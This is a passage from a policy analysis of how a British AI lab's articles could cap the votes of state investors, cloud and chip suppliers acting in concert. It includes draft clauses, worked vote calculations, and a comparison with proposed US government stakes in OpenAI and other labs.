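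Investors who join a financing tied to supply contracts are harder to define. A presumption covering everyone in the same funding round would link dozens of ordinary funds. It could instead cover investors in a single deal in which the lab also agreed to buy from at least one of them. Microsoft and Nvidia's November 2025 agreement with Anthropic would fit that definition. At Example Lab, the presumption would link the chip supplier and the first cloud provider, which together hold 20%, if they had invested in the same way. Investors' lawyers could split the next deal into contracts signed a month apart, so the adjudicator would need the power to treat connected contracts as one.

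The Code's 30% threshold for joint ventures is too high for a project like Stargate, where four equal partners would each have 25%. A 10% threshold would cover them, but it would also link companies whose venture has nothing to do with the lab. The clause could apply the lower threshold only to ventures that earn most of their revenue from the lab. Stargate would probably meet that test, but the data-centre partnership that includes Microsoft, MGX and Nvidia probably would not, because it serves the whole market.

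A presumption based on matching vetoes would be much less useful, because investors in the same round often receive identical rights by buying the same class of shares. Adding their votes together also does not address the danger, since an 8% investor with a veto over the lab's choice of cloud provider can block a change of provider on its own. Requiring the government's consent before the lab gives anyone such a veto would be more effective.

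### Limits that need no proof of cooperation

A cap on all state investors would remove the need to show contact between State A and State B. It could count a company's shares as a state's only if the state owned at least 25% of the company. It should not copy the "any stake" test in Britain's newspaper law, which could class most large technology companies as state investors. The cap should also exempt the British government, in case it buys ordinary shares in the lab.

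A cap on all major suppliers would be new, and it is the only one of these rules certain to cover Example Lab's three suppliers if they had never spoken to each other. The clause could define a major supplier as any company that received more than 10% of the lab's spending on computing in the previous year. This threshold would give the lab a reason to buy from more suppliers and so depend less on each.

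The cap would restrict the lab's fundraising most if it limited shares as well as votes. The three suppliers hold 29 of every 100 shares. To bring them down to 25% without making them sell, the lab would have to issue 16 new shares to other investors for every 100 existing ones, because 29 / 116 = 25%. A lab worth £100 billion would have to raise £16 billion from other investors before a supplier could buy another share. The suppliers could lend the lab money instead, as Google agreed to do if its purchase of Anthropic shares went past its ceiling.

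Contractual rights do not convert easily into percentages, and a rule that counted an exclusive supply contract as, say, 10% of the votes would be arbitrary. The clause could instead require the government's consent for named contract terms, such as a veto over the choice of supplier, an exclusive right to supply computing power, or early access to unreleased models. The lab would then have to show normally secret contracts to the government, and it might wait weeks for an answer while a competitor bought the same chips.

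### Finding out who is behind the shares

Section 793 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets a public company send a notice to anyone it reasonably believes has, or had in the previous three years, an interest in its shares. The recipient must say who else has an interest in the same shares, as far as it knows, and whether those people have an agreement or arrangement about using the shares' rights. A recipient who has sold the shares must name the next holder if the notice asks. The company can then send that holder a notice, and so trace the shares through a chain of nominees like the one that hid the owners at Northern Minerals.

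The law firm Fieldfisher notes that companies use these notices to investigate unusual share movements, typically when they suspect someone is building a stake. The Act's definition of an interest extends to trusts and offshore companies. But the company learns only what the recipient knew and chose to disclose when it replied. Pegers (2026) points out in *Section 793* that Britain has no real-time view of shareholders.

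Example Lab could use section 793 only if it became a public company, which it could do without listing its shares. Otherwise it would have to write a similar power into its articles. In either case it should write its own question, because the question in the Act covers arrangements between people with interests in the same shares. Two cloud providers that each own separate shares could argue that the Act's question does not cover an informal understanding on voting.

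A person who ignores a section 793 notice or knowingly gives false information can go to prison for up to two years, and the company can ask a court to restrict the shares. These penalties may do little to deter a supplier in another country. LSEG's articles provide a quicker sanction. If a holder has not answered after 14 days, its shares lose their votes, and if they make up at least 0.25% of their class, the directors can also withhold dividends and refuse most transfers.

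Directors can also misuse this power. Walker Morris' *Section 793 notices* describes how the oil company JKX sent a notice to Eclairs, a shareholder it suspected of trying to destabilise the company. JKX's board then suspended Eclairs' votes shortly before a general meeting. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board, because directors may not use such a power to influence the result of a shareholder vote.

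### Who decides, and what investors can safely do

Neither the lab's board nor a minister is an ideal judge of whether investors are acting in concert. The board may need chips from a supplier that is also an investor, and a minister may have diplomatic reasons to favour or punish a particular state's fund. A workable arrangement would let the board or the government refer a case to the adjudicator, who would have 30 days to give a decision with reasons. The government would then decide only whether to consent to a group that the adjudicator had found to be acting in concert.

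An investor could rebut a presumption with its voting records, its internal rules on who decides how to vote, and a statement signed by a senior officer. The Panel asks for compelling evidence, but a private lab could accept proof on the balance of probabilities, because its clause would cover more relationships and so wrongly presume more investors to be acting in concert. The presumption should apply again if the facts change, and an investor that lied to rebut it should lose its votes until the government agrees to restore them.

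Passive funds need an exemption that they can actually meet. The one in the Williams poison pill covered at most three shareholders. For Example Lab, it could cover any fund with less than 5% that has no board seat, no veto and no supply contract with the lab. The clause should also protect conversation. Illustrative wording:

> Shareholders do not act in concert merely because they talk to each other or to the board, or vote the same way.

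Suppliers could exploit this rule by stating their views at a conference and leaving each other to draw conclusions. The clause could withhold the protection from suppliers that discuss their own contracts with the lab. Competition law already gives rival suppliers a reason to avoid such conversations.

### Limiting votes instead of forcing a sale

A forced sale is a poor remedy at a private lab, which has no market for its shares and may have few buyers able to pay. Suspending the investor's votes would let it keep its money in the company, but would also make everyone else's votes count for more.

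Suppose Example Lab's two cloud providers broke the 15% limit by agreeing how to vote their 21%. If the clause suspended all their votes, the three state funds' share would rise from 22% to 22 / 79 = 27.8%, enough to block a special resolution. It would be safer to suspend just enough votes to bring the cloud providers down to 15% of those that remain. That would suspend about 7 of their 21 percentage points and leave the state funds with 23.7%.

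Limited-voting shares would have the same effect without a penalty. If 7.8 of the cloud providers' 21 shares carried a tenth of a vote each, the providers would keep 21% of the profits and have 15% of the votes. The lab could offer such shares from the start. If a group wanted full votes, it could ask for the government's consent, and the clause could treat no reply within 30 days as approval.

### Two complete clauses at Example Lab

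The narrow clause relies on the Takeover Code. Illustrative wording:

> (1) No investor may cast more than 15% of the available votes without the special shareholder's consent. Investors acting in concert share one limit. (2) "Acting in concert" has the meaning given in the Takeover Code on the date of these articles. An independent adjudicator applies that definition as the Takeover Panel would. (3) The founders are exempt, and their votes do not count towards anyone's limit.

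The broad clause keeps the 15% limit, the adjudicator and the founders' exemption, but replaces the definition. Illustrative wording:

> 1. Investors act in concert if they have an understanding about using votes or contracts to influence the company's choice of suppliers, access to its models, its security or the appointment of most of its board.
> 2. The adjudicator presumes that investors act in concert if one state controls them, if they invested through a single deal that included a supply contract, or if each owns at least 10% of a venture that earns most of its revenue from the company.
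> 3. Foreign state investors together may cast no more than 15% of the available votes, and major suppliers together no more than 25%.
> 4. The company may not give anyone a veto over the subjects in paragraph 1 without the special shareholder's consent.
> 5. Shareholders do not act in concert merely because they talk to each other or to the board, or vote the same way.

| Situation | Narrow clause | Broad clause |
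|---|---|---|
| State A cannot show that its two funds are independent | 15% limit applies to their 16% | All three state funds share a 15% limit |
| State A shows that they are independent | No effect | All three state funds share a 15% limit |
| The cloud providers agree to oppose new data centres | Probably no effect | 15% limit applies to their 21% |
| The cloud providers try to replace most of the board with their own executives | 15% limit applies to their 21% | 15% limit applies to their 21% |
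| The chip supplier and first cloud provider invest through one deal tied to purchases | No effect | 15% limit applies to their 20%, unless they rebut the presumption |
| The three suppliers have never discussed the lab | No effect | They share a 25% limit |
| The chip supplier asks for a veto over the choice of cloud provider | No effect | Needs consent |
| Two pension funds jointly ask for more model tests | No effect | No effect |

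If none of the investors had discussed the lab and State A could not rebut the presumption, the narrow clause would change very little. State A would lose about 1.2 of its 16 votes. The six foreign investors would still have 50.4% of the remaining votes, and the three suppliers 29.3%.

Under the broad clause, the state funds would have 15% of the available votes and the suppliers 25%, leaving 60% for the founders, staff and British funds. Those remaining shareholders have 49 votes, so the total available would be 49 / 0.6 = 81.7 votes. The state funds could therefore cast 12.3 of their 22 votes, and the suppliers 20.4 of their 29.

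The suppliers could no longer block a special resolution by themselves if everyone else voted. If a British fund with 2% stayed away, the suppliers would have 25.6% of the votes cast and could block it again. A limit of 20% would be more reliable, but it would take away almost half of the suppliers' votes although nobody had shown they had done anything wrong. The broad clause would also strengthen the founders, whose 20 votes would rise from 20% to 24.5% of the total.

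### What investors could object to

Investors may pay less for shares that can lose their votes, or invest in another lab instead. Fortune (2026) describes the leading AI companies as burning tens of billions of dollars a year, so even a small discount could be expensive. The LSEG deal is some evidence that large investors will accept fewer votes than their money would normally buy, and Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares with no ordinary votes. But Refinitiv's sellers had a business to sell and could convert their shares later, while a potential investor in Example Lab could decide not to invest.

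Uncertainty would deter some of the same people. Investors could ask the adjudicator for a ruling before they buy, and the lab could publish anonymized summaries of past decisions. Even so, lawyers would need several years of rulings before they could predict the broad clause's effect as well as they can predict the Code's.

A minister could also use consent as a bargaining tool, for example by approving a state fund in return for a trade deal. The clause could limit the grounds for refusal to national security and require written reasons. These terms would help an investor challenge a refusal in court, but judges usually defer to ministers on national security.

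Many trade and investment treaties also require a government to treat foreign investors no worse than its own, usually with an exception for security. The supplier cap would be easier to defend than the state cap because it would apply to British suppliers too. An existing shareholder that lost votes might also claim compensation under an investment treaty. The government would reduce both risks if the clause applied only to shares bought after the lab adopted it, but Example Lab's six foreign investors would then keep all their current votes.

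### American labs and the proposed US government stakes

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so Britain could not add any of this to their constitutions without their agreement. A special share in a British subsidiary would be easier to obtain and could protect a data centre or a research team in Britain. But the investors own shares in the American parent, so there would be no outside votes in the subsidiary to count. The British government might achieve more through a contract. It could buy a lab's services on condition that the lab tells it about large investors and any vetoes they obtain, and it could end the contract if the lab failed to do so.

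The US government is better placed to demand a share, and politicians and companies proposed several versions in 2026. OpenAI discussed giving it a 5% stake, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* valued the stake at nearly $43 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation at the time. Sam Altman suggested that Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI should also contribute 5% to public funds, which would need approval from Congress, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

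Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer. His bill would take a one-time 50% stake, paid in stock, from any AI company with annual revenue above $200 million, according to scenarica, in *The Shareholder's Brake*, a newsletter. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, quotes his argument that the government could use its votes and board seats to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Altman's version includes neither the board seats nor the 50% stake, as Chivers (2026) points out in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*.

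These plans and the government's existing stakes in other industries define its power in different ways.

| Company | What the government gets | Source of its power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as discussed | 5% of the shares | No board seats proposed |
| Large AI companies, under Sanders' bill | 50% of the shares | Votes and board seats |
| Intel | Nearly 10% of the shares | No board seats, but a right to buy 5% more if Intel loses majority control of its chip manufacturing |
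| US Steel | A golden share without equity | Veto over decisions such as plant closures |

With exactly half the votes, the government could block any ordinary resolution but could not pass one alone. Intel's terms are closer to a special share, because they respond to a change the government fears. Similar terms for an AI lab could give the government extra rights if the lab transferred control of its models or its computing business. As SAN, Chivers and the American Action Forum describe the plans, however, none includes a rule for adding together other investors' stakes. The US government could own 5% of a lab whose suppliers controlled 30% and have no way to object if the suppliers cooperated.

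An equity stake also gives the regulator a financial interest. Engadget reports that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models and asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6. As Axios notes, a government with shares in OpenAI would have a vested interest in such decisions. If it owned shares only in OpenAI, it would gain from treating Anthropic more strictly. Altman's plan for equal stakes in every lab would remove that bias, but the government would still make money when it let a profitable model go on sale.

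A special share without equity avoids this conflict, but it does not satisfy critics of state influence. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, argues that even a small stake gives politicians powerful control when they can influence business decisions, and that government ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and favouritism. That is too sweeping, since Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems have grown into global companies while the British government held special shares in both. But those shares give the government a short list of vetoes, while the broad clause for Example Lab would give a minister a say over supply contracts, which the lab may have to sign every few months.
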